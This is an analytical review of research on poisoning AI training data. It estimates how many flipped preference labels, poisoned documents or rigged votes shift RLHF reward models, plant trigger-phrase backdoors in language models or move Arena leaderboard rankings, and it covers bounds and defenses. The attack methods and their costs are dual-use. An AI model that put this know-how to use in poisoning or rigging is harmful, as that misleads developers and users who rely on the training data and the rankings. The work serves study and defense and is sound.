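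An influence function estimates the effect of giving a label more or less weight, which differs from the effect of flipping it. In the evenly split example, deleting a label moves the model's weight only half as far as flipping it does. To estimate the effect of a flip, one would replace the training example's gradient with the change in gradient that the flip causes.

Min and colleagues made the calculation feasible by approximating the inverse matrix and compressing each example's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons takes about 11 hours, and the influence calculation then takes a minute and a half.

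They tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset of preferences for helpful answers. They flipped 6.56% of the labels (984) to favor longer answers in one experiment, and 4.17% (about 626) to favor sycophantic answers in another. They then ranked all the labels by how much each one increased the reward model's error on trusted comparisons that favored concise or less sycophantic answers.

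For a random pair of one flipped and one unflipped label, this ranking put the flipped label higher about 80% of the time in the length experiment and 71% in the sycophancy experiment. Chance would give 50%, and the other scoring methods tested managed about 60%. Among the original labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 that the method ranked as most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

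Influence functions are useful for finding suspicious labels, but a cost estimate also requires accurate predictions of the size of the effect, which these detection rates don't test. Min and colleagues note that their approximation error may grow with the size of the model, and that computing exact influences for comparison is infeasible. The results also depend on the trusted comparisons. When these came from a different dataset, the method ranked the flipped label higher only 62% of the time.

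Influence functions also estimate the effect of small changes, so adding up the estimates for thousands of flips can be misleading. Even in the one-feature example, 4,000 flips move the weight by 2.20, but multiplying the effect of the first flip by 4,000 gives 1.60.

### A dose-response experiment

Corrupting the labels and retraining the model avoids these approximations. Wu (2026) did this in *Aligning to Illusions*, a study of choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the alternative. In the human part of the study, 50 online raters compared chatbot answers and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked, and they noticed the swap only 9% of the time. Asking raters to explain their labels may therefore catch few reversals.

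For the training experiment, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data and swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Wu trained reward models from two language models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion, repeating each condition five times for DeBERTa and three times for Gemma. Wu then tested every reward model on 8,552 uncorrupted comparisons.

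Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels swapped and dropped to chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

The reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred answer outscores the rejected one, shrank much sooner. Wu fitted a curve to the results and estimated that swapping 16.3% of the labels (about 26,000) would halve DeBERTa's margin, and swapping 32.6% (about 52,000) would halve Gemma's.

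The Bradley-Terry model explains why the two measures come apart. If a share *p* of raters prefer an answer and someone swaps a random share *s* of the labels, the recorded preference becomes

*q* = 0.5 + (1 − 2*s*)(*p* − 0.5)

If *s* is below one half, *q* stays on the same side of 50% as *p*. Given enough data, the better answer still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change, but the better answer's lead shrinks. With 10% of labels swapped, a one-point lead drops to 0.78 and a three-point lead to 1.83. With 30% swapped, the same leads drop to 0.37 and 0.76.

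Under this formula, swapping 25% of the labels is always enough to halve a lead, and a smaller share is enough for large leads. DeBERTa's 16.3% fits the formula, but Gemma's 32.6% does not. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust. The Gemma estimate is also less certain because Wu tested no rates between 30% and 50%, so it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

RLHF weighs the reward model's score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If every margin halves, the penalty counts for twice as much relative to the score, unless the developer rescales the scores.

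Swapping labels also changed the order of answers, and rescaling can't repair that. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa reversed its preference on 11% of the test comparisons relative to the version trained on clean labels. With 30% swapped, it reversed 20%. Such reversals barely change accuracy when some of them correct earlier mistakes. The corrupted models also relied more on length, whose correlation with the score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

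Wu then checked whether corrupted reward models choose worse answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from samples of up to 64, and the uncorrupted reward model scored the selected answer. Choosing from more answers helped less as corruption increased, and didn't help at all at 50%. But each corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer who saw only those scores would think that selection was working. Because a reward model rather than a person judged the answers, the test measures distance from the uncorrupted model more than loss of quality for users.

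Statistical tests could detect corruption even at the 10% level, but they required several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and developers usually have neither.

### Random and targeted flips

Random swaps partly cancel out, because some might favor longer answers and others shorter ones. An attacker can do more damage by choosing swaps that push in the same direction. Wu compared two ways of choosing which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping the comparisons with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. DeBERTa reversed 40% of its test preferences after the small-margin swaps and 23% after the large-margin swaps.

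Choice blindness makes this result more worrying. The language models Wu tested as judges were more likely to accept a swapped choice when their original preference was weak. If human raters behave the same way, undetected errors will be most common in comparisons where the rater's preference is weak, which is also where they do the most harm.

But the linear model predicts the opposite. When leads are modest, flipping a label reduces the average margin roughly in proportion to that comparison's margin, so flipping the clearest comparisons should do the most damage. Yang and colleagues use related reasoning in their defense, which removes the comparisons with the largest feature differences. The discrepancy may arise because a real reward model can learn new features instead of only reweighting fixed ones. Wu tested targeted swaps only at 30%, so it isn't clear whether close comparisons are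 also the most sensitive when an attacker controls 1% of the labels.

Causing a particular outcome is a different problem from weakening the signal in general, and Kusaka and colleagues treat it as finding the fewest label flips that produce that outcome.

### Share or absolute number

In the apology example, flipping 500 of 10,000 comparisons has the same effect as flipping five of 100, because the share is 5% in both cases. If a developer collects ten times as many comparisons of the same kind, an attacker needs ten times as many flips for the same effect. The same reasoning applies to a public leaderboard that fits the Bradley-Terry formula, where the relevant share is of the votes on a particular model.

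Experiments on other kinds of training data seem to contradict this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents to the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish only when the prompt contained a certain trigger phrase.

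One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from example answers. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger in more than 80% of cases, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number barely grows, increasing with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

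Curvature may reconcile these results with the apology example. The 10,000 comparisons in that example all bear on apologies, but honest text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger phrase, so even billions of words of it add almost no curvature in that direction. If this is right, the effect of an attack depends on the attacker's share of the relevant data, and for a backdoor nearly all of that data comes from the attacker.

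The number of examples needed to plant a backdoor still depends on how the model is trained. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, the number rose from 20 to 90. Later training on clean data also weakened the backdoors, and in some cases almost removed them.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines a model's overall ability to predict clean text instead of its response to a trigger, and finds that the poisoned share of the data does matter for that ability. In the standard theory, the parameters move by the poisoned share times the inverse curvature times the difference between the poisoned and clean gradients, much as in the linear reward model. The loss of quality then grows with the square of the share. In the paper's training runs, the loss of quality grew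 as a different power of the share, and that power changed with model size and training time, so the standard theory is at best incomplete.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that clean data can even strengthen an attack. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael, but the model never did so when trained on those examples alone. When they mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the name, the model answered prompts containing it in German 72% of the time. When they fixed the dataset size at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 59% with 30% of the examples poisoned and vanished with all of them poisoned.

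Their explanation resembles the example of length and politeness. In the poisoned data the name always appears together with the task, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and training favors the task. Clean examples show the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model gives the strength of the learned backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

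*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and closely matching clean examples, and *a* and *c* measure how hard it is to train the model to link German to the task and to the name, respectively. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones. More clean data can't make up for too few poisoned examples, because it doesn't reduce the term *c*/*n*ₚ. In the experiment with 100,000 clean examples, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones. Neither the share nor the number of poisoned examples is enough on its own to predict the result.

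### Why 250 may not carry over to preference labels

None of these experiments used preference labels, and the evidence on preference labels suggests that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a general backdoor through RLHF. In a dataset the size of Wu's, 5% would be about 32 times as many examples as the 250 documents that sufficed in pretraining. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* finds in theory that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add depends on how many honest ones there are and which features they cover. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* summarizes this result as the number growing linearly with the size of the original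 dataset.

A false preference label is likely to affect a model differently from a poisoned document. The document contains the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, but a label only ranks two answers. In RLHF, a label also affects the language model only through the reward model's scores. An attacker who can only flip labels can't insert a trigger phrase, and usually has to counteract honest labels on the same kind of question.

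A large dataset gives weak protection on rare subjects. A dataset of 160,800 comparisons may include only 100 about drug interactions, for example. To the extent that the reward model treats that subject separately, flipping five of those labels could shift an evenly split preference to 55%. Another 100,000 comparisons about cooking or poetry would do little to prevent this.

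## What is the smallest number of false labels that buys a chosen outcome?

Flipping five labels about drug interactions might shift one preference. An attacker may have a broader aim, such as a model that gives longer answers to every question. Many sets of false labels can lead to the same model, and the cost of manipulation is the size of the smallest such set. Kusaka and colleagues showed how to calculate it for reward models whose features stay fixed during training.

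### The attacker and the cost

The reward model is linear, with several thousand weighted features. The attacker wants training to produce a target set of scores. The attack also succeeds if the scores have the same differences as the target between answers to the same prompt, because they lead to the same language model.

The attacker can change any label in the dataset. For each comparison, let θ be the probability that the label favors the first answer. The cost of an attack is the total change in these probabilities:

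Cost = Σ |θ after − θ before|

A complete flip has a cost of 1. If three of the ten raters labeling a comparison switch sides, θ changes by 0.3 and the cost is 0.3.

### Labels matter only through a few sums

Let *d* be the first answer's features minus the second's, and let *p* be the reward model's probability that a rater prefers the first answer. At the best-fitting weights the gradient of the loss is zero, which means that

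Σ θ*d* = Σ *pd*

The labels appear only on the left, in a sum of feature differences weighted by θ. Two sets of labels with the same weighted sum therefore give the same reward model. Each feature has one such sum, so the labels on 160,800 comparisons affect a reward model with 3,072 features through only 3,072 numbers. This gives the attacker many choices of which labels to change.

The attacker must then find the smallest total change in θ that brings the sums to the values the target requires, while keeping every θ between 0 and 1. Kusaka and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to the original one if the comparisons in the dataset cover every direction in which the features of two answers can differ.

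The new problem is a convex program. If two changes both reach the target, any blend of them does too, and the blend's objective value is never higher than the higher of the two. A solution that no small adjustment can improve is therefore the best overall, and standard software can find it.

### Six comparisons

Suppose the reward model has a single feature and the dataset has six comparisons. The feature difference is 3 in one comparison and 1 in the other five, and all six labels favor the first answer. The weighted sum is 8.

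Flipping three of the small comparisons lowers the sum to 5, and so does flipping the large one. Both attacks give the feature a weight of about 0.30, so the reward models are identical. Counting the flips in the three-label attack would therefore overstate the smallest number of false labels needed, which is one.

The same dataset gives these figures for other targets:

| Required fall in the sum | Weight after the attack | Lower bound | Minimum cost | Upper bound | Fewest whole flips |
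|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.14 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.71 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2 |
| 5 | −0.30 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |

A fall of 4 makes the reward model indifferent to the feature, and a fall of 5 reverses its preference.

The table gives the number of flips needed to hit each target exactly, so a fall of 2 takes two whole flips while a fall of 3 takes only one. An attacker who wanted a fall of *at least* 2 would flip only the large comparison.

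### The lower and upper bounds

Kusaka and colleagues also prove bounds that don't require solving the convex program. Let ζ be the list of differences between the label probabilities that the target reward model predicts and the honest ones. Part of ζ changes the weighted sums and the rest has no effect on them. Write *P*ζ for the part that does. (If *D* is the matrix whose columns are the feature differences and *D*⁺ is its pseudoinverse, then *P* = *D*⁺*D*.) The lower bound is

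Cost ≥ ‖*P*ζ‖₂² / ‖*P*ζ‖∞

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of *P*ζ, and the denominator is the largest absolute value among those entries. With one feature, the ratio is the required change in the sum divided by the largest feature difference. In the six-comparison example, lowering the sum by 3 therefore requires at least 3/3 = 1 false label.

The upper bound uses the fact that *P*ζ is itself a change in the labels that produces the target. For a fall of 3, it lowers the probability for the large comparison by 9/14 and for each small one by 3/14, a total of 1.71. This works only if every probability stays between 0 and 1. When some would not, Kusaka and colleagues blend *P*ζ with ζ until they all do:

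Cost ≤ the smaller of ‖(*a*ζ + *bP*ζ) / (*a* + *b*)‖₁ and ‖ζ‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, *a* is the furthest that *P*ζ would push any probability out of range, and *b* is the smallest distance from any of the target's probabilities to 0 or 1.

The lower bound allows the same label to be flipped more than once, which is impossible. For a fall of 5, it counts the large comparison 1.67 times. The attacker can flip that comparison only once and then needs two small flips, for a total of 3 flips.

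On random data with 1,000 or 3,000 features, the minimum number of label flips always fell between the lower bound and ‖*P*ζ‖₁. These two values differed by a factor of about three to four, which is close enough for a developer to learn whether an attack takes hundreds of flips or thousands.

A developer can also use the lower bound to decide how many comparisons to give an untrusted rater. A rater who labels *k* comparisons cannot cause any target outcome whose lower bound is above *k*.

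### More features, fewer shortcuts

Every extra feature adds a sum that the false labels have to match. Kusaka and colleagues prove that if one set of features can express everything another can, reaching the same target takes at least as many false labels with the first set as with the second.

The six comparisons show why. The target weight of 0.30 gives the first answer a 71% chance of winning the large comparison and a 57% chance of winning each small one. With one feature, one flip is enough to produce this target. If a second feature differs only in the large comparison, training can fit that comparison separately. The attacker must then lower the label probability to 71% in the large comparison and to an average of 57% across the other five, which raises the expected number of flips from 1 to 2.42.

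If there are at least as many features as comparisons, and no comparison's feature difference is a linear combination of the others', only one set of label probabilities gives the target, so an attacker can't find another set that needs fewer false labels.

The theorem covers a fixed target, so it does not show that attacking a large reward model always takes many flipped labels. Richer features also let the attacker choose targets that a simpler model could not represent, such as a change confined to one rare subject, which may take very few flips.

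### When the model learns its own features

Developers usually train the whole reward model, including its features, which makes the guarantees much weaker. Several reward models may then fit the same labels equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the starting point and the training method. Kusaka and colleagues therefore relax the definition of success to include any attack that makes the target one of the best-fitting reward models, even if training might arrive at another.

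Under this definition, the attacker never has to pay more than the minimum for the target's own features, and may pay far less. In the worst case for the developer, the model learns features so closely tied to the target that only one sum still matters. Let *s* be the target's lead for the first answer in each comparison. The lower bound becomes

Cost ≥ |Σ *s*ζ| / (largest |*s*|)

Suppose an attack flips 1,000 labels, each towards an answer that the target favors by 0.1 points, and the target's largest lead anywhere in the dataset is 5 points. The theorem's lower bound is then 1,000 × 0.1 / 5 = 20 flips. The smallest number of flips needed could be as low as 20 or as high as 1,000, and the theorem doesn't narrow that range.

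Kusaka and colleagues consider this worst case too pessimistic because suitable features may not exist, or training may not find them. Nobody has proved a bound for the more realistic case in which the features change only a little during training.

### Savings in real training runs

Kusaka and colleagues then tested whether the fixed-feature theory predicts anything about full language models. They took a published attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. Treating the features as fixed, they calculated a smaller set of flips that should have the same effect. They trained three language models with DPO on each version of the labels. The features changed during training, so the theory did not guarantee that the two sets would have the same effect.

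The experiments used two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF with 73,907 comparisons and HH-RLHF with 160,800. The last two columns show how much longer the answers were, on average, than those from a model trained on the original labels.

| Dataset | Model | Features | Reduction in flips | Longer answers, original attack | Longer answers, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
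| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

As the theory predicts, the reduction in flipped labels is larger on the larger dataset and shrinks as the number of features grows. On HH-RLHF, the more efficient attacks flip between about 5,600 and 6,430 labels instead of 8,040.

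A third dataset, with 3,820 comparisons, gave no savings. Kusaka and colleagues set aside a fifth of it for testing, which left 3,056 comparisons, slightly fewer than the 3,072 features of the smallest model. On random data, savings appeared only once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

The effects are less convincing than the reduction in label flips. On HH-RLHF, all three models lengthened their answers less under the attack with fewer flips than under the original. For the two Llama models, the drop is within the margin of error because the results of the original attack varied so much. The drop is clear for Phi-3.5-mini, where the attack used 30% fewer flips but lost half its effect. Each flip achieved less than before, so that run is not evidence that fewer flips can produce the same outcome.

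Kusaka and colleagues also don't report how well the original attack would have worked with the same reduced number of flips. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the reduction was only 8% to 13%, flipping fewer labels with the original attack might have worked about as well. The experiments therefore don't establish how many more labels the original attack flips than it needs to.

### Counting whole labels

When each comparison has a single label, an attacker can only flip it or leave it alone. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* counts these flips for a simplified form of DPO in which each flip changes the gradient by a fixed vector. The attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to *g*, which measures how strongly the honest labels pull the model away from the attacker's target. If the honest labels already produce that target, *g* is zero.

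This version of the problem is much harder to solve. With whole labels, even deciding whether any set of flips reaches the target is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large dataset. There may also be no solution. In the six-comparison example, whole flips can lower the sum by 2 or 3 but not by 2.5. The paper therefore assumes that a successful attack exists and allows the attacker to miss the required total by a tolerance ε.

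A simple lower bound avoids the search:

Number of flips ≥ (‖*g*‖ − ε) / 2β

β is the DPO setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting version. The paper scales the features so that one flip can move the gradient by at most 2β, and the bound divides the distance to cover by the longest possible step. If β is 0.1 and *g* has length 40, an exact attack needs at least 200 flips, and one with a tolerance of 4 needs at least 180.

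The true number is usually higher because flips rarely all push in the same direction. The paper proves that no attack with *K* flips can succeed if

(‖*g*‖ − ε)² > *B*² (*K* + μ*K*(*K* − 1))

*B* is the length of the longest step that any flip in the dataset causes, and μ measures how closely the two most similar steps align, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. Suppose the attacker must cover a distance of 10 with steps of length 1 and no tolerance. If two steps are parallel, the formula rules out attacks with 9 or fewer flips. If μ is 0.2, it rules out attacks with 20 or fewer, and if all steps are perpendicular, 99 or fewer.

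A developer could calculate such a certificate before training, and it would hold however the flips were chosen. But each certificate covers only one target, whereas the robust training method of Yang and colleagues limits the effect of any *K* flips, whatever their purpose. Failing the test also doesn't mean that an attack exists.

The experiments with whole labels are small. In one, the researchers flipped 7 of 50 real comparisons and used the resulting model as the target, so they knew a solution existed. Their search methods recovered exactly those seven flips. The larger test used 401 comparisons and ten flips. Kusaka and colleagues handled 160,800 comparisons by solving the easier problem and rounding the answer to whole labels. On random data with one label per comparison, rounding changed the attack's effect on the reward model's predictions by around 10% if the dataset was large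 enough.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* gives bounds for attackers who add comparisons instead of flipping labels. It makes a stronger assumption, that the attacker can write an answer with any desired combination of features. The bounds suggest that when the target is far from the model's starting version, DPO stays closer to the starting version under attack than RLHF does.

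### Labels collected during training

The cases so far assume that the dataset is complete before training begins. In online RLHF, the system learns while it collects comparisons, and its current behavior determines what raters see next. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues studied an attacker who intercepts these comparisons and changes some of the results.

In one simulation, an agent moved on an 11-by-11 grid. Honest feedback taught it to move right, and the attacker wanted it to move down. The attack worked, and the number of behaviors with falsified comparisons grew more slowly than the number the agent tried. Once the agent had learned that other moves scored badly, it seldom tried them, so the attacker had less and less to falsify. An attacker who corrupts a finished dataset doesn't have this advantage, because the honest labels stay in it.

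The theorem is less informative than the simulation. It gives an upper bound of *m* × *C* on the number of comparisons an attacker needs to change, where *m* is the number of times raters judge each behavior and *C* is the number of behaviors the system needs to sample. That product is enough to cover every comparison the system requests, so the theorem shows that the number of changes needed is finite but not that it is small. There is no matching lower bound.

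Other learning methods make a lasting attack more expensive. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, designed a learner that gives less weight to comparisons about which it is uncertain. They measure harm by regret, the total reward lost over *T* rounds by not choosing the best answers. If the attacker flips at most *F* labels, regret is at most on the order of

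*d*√*T* / κ + *dF* / κ

Here *d* is the number of features, κ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts score differences into probabilities, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The left-hand term is the loss from learning with noisy labels even without an attack, and the right-hand term is the loss that flips add. To make this learner lose a fixed amount in every round, an attacker must flip labels at a steady rate, so an attack that lasts twice as long takes about twice as many flips. Di and colleagues also prove that no learner can do much better.

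The constants can be large, though. For Bradley-Terry scores with leads of up to five points, κ is about 0.0066, which multiplies the damage term by about 150. The learner also needs a good estimate of how many labels the attacker can flip.

Training a system to avoid bad outcomes can weaken the guarantee. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) prove a similar bound for a system that maximizes its average result over only the worst cases. If those are the worst 5%, the damage term grows 20-fold and the ordinary learning term about 4.5-fold. These are upper limits, so the actual damage from each flipped label may grow less.

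Yang, Lyu and colleagues also propose a defense against attackers who can change only a limited number of the comparisons for each behavior. In their simulation, the agent chose the best move 97.72% of the time both with and without an attack. But this is a very weak test, because their settings work out to about eight trillion comparisons per behavior and the attacker changed only a few million, fewer than one in a million.

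### Which way the assumptions push

Most of these results assume that the attacker knows the whole dataset and the model's features. A hired rater sees only the comparisons in their own batch and probably knows nothing about the features, so they would need more flips than the minimum. The lower bounds are therefore cautious, because they understate the number of flips a real attacker needs and a developer who relies on them errs on the side of safety. The upper bounds may also be too low for a real attacker.

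Letting label probabilities change continuously can also lower the minimum but never raise it, because every set of whole flips is also a permitted change in probabilities. The lower bound of Kusaka and colleagues therefore still holds for whole flips, but their upper bound may not.

Assuming an exact target has the opposite effect, and this assumption is the most likely to mislead a developer. Suppose it takes at least 3,000 flips to produce one particular reward model that favors long answers. Thousands of other reward models also favor long answers, and one of them may take only 300. An attacker who only wants longer answers will choose the model that needs the fewest flips, so a lower bound for a single target overstates the protection against that behavior. A proper bound would cover every reward model that produces the behavior, and neither formulation provides one.

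While the features stay fixed, the gradient at every step of training depends on the labels only through the weighted sums. If each step uses the whole dataset, two sets of labels with equal sums therefore produce the same model, even if the developer stops training before reaching the optimum. This matters for the six-comparison example because the original labels are unanimous and the best-fitting weight is infinite, so training can never reach it.

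That argument and the certificates for simplified DPO both fail when features are learned. In a full language model, the effect of a flip changes during training, and training may not end at a target even if all the gradients balance there. Kusaka and colleagues' single-sum bound allows for learned features but assumes that training finds a best fit to the labels. If training stops short of that, a model could show the attacker's chosen behavior after fewer flips than the bound's minimum.

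## How many votes does it take to move a public leaderboard?

A public leaderboard is easier to analyze than a language model that learns its own features. Arena fits one score to each model, so researchers can add false votes to a copy of its records, recalculate the scores and see exactly what changes. Several groups have done this with votes Arena has released.

### From votes to ranks

Besides picking the better answer, a visitor to Arena can declare a tie, which counts as half a win for each model. Arena stretches the Bradley-Terry scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one:

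P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. The formula translates a seven-point lead into winning 51% of the votes between the two. The leader would win only 55% of the votes against the 15th model, which had 1,493 points.

Each vote involves two models, so the average model has about 43,000 votes. Suppose a model has won half of its 43,000 votes against equally strong rivals whose scores stay fixed. Another 124 wins would raise its score by one point, and the next point would take about as many, so the score changes gradually with each vote.

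The same gain in points can move one model up several places and leave another where it is. The models in seventh to tenth place had 1,503, 1,502, 1,502 and 1,501 points. If the tenth-place model had the record in the example, about 250 extra wins would raise its score by just over two points and move it up three places. The same gain would leave Gemini 4 Argon in second place, because it needs seven more points, or about 880 extra wins, to reach first.

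Arena publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a model's position in the list of scores. The rank spread is the range of positions the model could hold, given the margins of error on all the scores. If every score had a margin of three points either way, the 10th-placed model could belong anywhere from 5th to 13th. Studies of false votes mostly measure raw rank, which is easier to change than a lead that exceeds the margins of error.

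### Votes and interactions

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of attacking Chatbot Arena, as the site was then called. They reported the weakness in August 2024 to the site's operators, who supplied a simulation platform and helped with the study. The voting records contained 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users.

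The researchers showed that an attacker can usually recognize a chosen model even when its name is hidden. Their simulated attacker recognized its target 95% of the time and voted only when the target seemed to be present. They counted false votes separately from interactions, which include all prompts the attacker submits, whether or not it votes.

| Target model | Existing votes | Change in rank | False votes | Interactions |
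|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 3rd | 2,367 | 144,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

Researchers simulated 16 moves, each shifting a model in the top five or bottom five up or down one place. Fourteen took fewer than 1,000 false votes. Pushing GPT-4o from third place to fourth took the most, 3,125. GPT-4o had 77,509 votes, more than any other model in the test.

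The number of votes needed to move up a place can vary widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 322 votes to reach fourth place, another 2,045 to reach third, and then only 760 more to pass the remaining two models.

LLaMA-13B, the lowest-ranked model, needed only 381 votes to rise four places because it started with so few. Those votes equaled 16% of its existing total, a larger share than the under 7% needed to take Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place.

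An attacker needs more interactions than votes because the site chooses which two models appear. If it draws pairs evenly from 129 models, any one model appears in about one battle in 65. Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet first takes 206,000 interactions, or 66 for every false vote. Most of the attacker's interactions therefore don't include the target model, and the operator can observe and limit all of them. Huang, Nasr and colleagues also give a general formula for the cost of an attack in dollars.

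LMArena shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users, as it explains in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Newly released models can also appear more often. Many of the 427 models are years old and may no longer take part in battles. A leading model therefore probably appears much more often than the one battle in 214 that even sampling would give.

Making models somewhat harder to recognize only slightly increases the number of votes an attacker needs. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues lowered the attacker's accuracy at identifying models from 100% to 90%, the votes needed to raise LLaMA-13B by 50 places increased from 1,246 to 1,383.

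### Votes on other models

An attacker can also change the target model's rank by voting on matchups between two other models, because the target's Bradley-Terry score depends on the strength of its opponents.

Suppose A has won 60 of 100 votes against C, B has won 65 of 100 against C, and A and B have never been compared directly. B ranks first. If C then receives nine more votes against B, B's record against C falls to 65 wins and 44 losses. B's odds against C are then 1.48 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 for A, so A moves into first place although it received no new votes.

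In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested vote rigging on about 1.7 million past votes. Their simulated attacker had 20,000 new battles to vote in, and could see the models' names and the full voting history. Voting only in battles that included the target model raised it by four places on average, while choosing votes in every battle to help the target raised it by about ten.

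They also ran a test in which the target never appeared in the new battles, and it still rose five or six places, depending on how the attacker chose the votes. The choice of votes is essential. In simulations by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, voting at random in battles without the target made little difference compared with abstaining.

The two papers' figures are easy to misread because what Min, Pang and colleagues call "votes" the other paper calls "interactions". Of their 20,000 battles, only about 310 would include a given model. An attacker who abstains from the rest casts about 310 false votes for an average gain of around four places, while an attacker who votes in every battle casts up to 20,000 for a gain of about ten. Abstaining takes fewer false votes per place gained, so it is better if the main concern is that each false vote risks detection. Voting in every battle takes less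 time per place gained, so it is better if the main constraint is time on the site.

According to the paper's abstract, hundreds of votes can improve a model's ranking, but the paper's main comparison uses 20,000. Its most realistic simulation was smaller, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes in English. The attacker had to identify the anonymous models and didn't know how the site chose them. Voting in every battle raised four target models by an average of about three to five places, compared with just under two for voting only in battles that included the target.

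Honest votes cast during the attack did little to cancel it. Even 100,000 of them reduced the target's gain by only about one place. Unlike traders, honest voters earn nothing by correcting a distortion.

### The Borda count

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain these effects using the Borda count, a much older voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second choice gets two points and the third gets one. The candidate with the most points wins.

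A well-known weakness of the rule is that the order of two candidates can depend on a third. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer B to A, so B wins when A and B are the only candidates. Then C enters, and those 55 voters rank the candidates B, A, C, while the other 45 rank them A, C, B. The totals are now 245 points for A, 210 for B and 145 for C, so A wins even though no one has changed their mind about A and B.

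Arena's visitors never rank all the models, but the Bradley-Terry formula produces much the same ranking as the Borda count, which orders models by their average chance of beating the others. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair of models meets equally often, a model with more wins must therefore have a higher score, so the two methods give the same ranking. Fleisig and colleagues take the general result from earlier work by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

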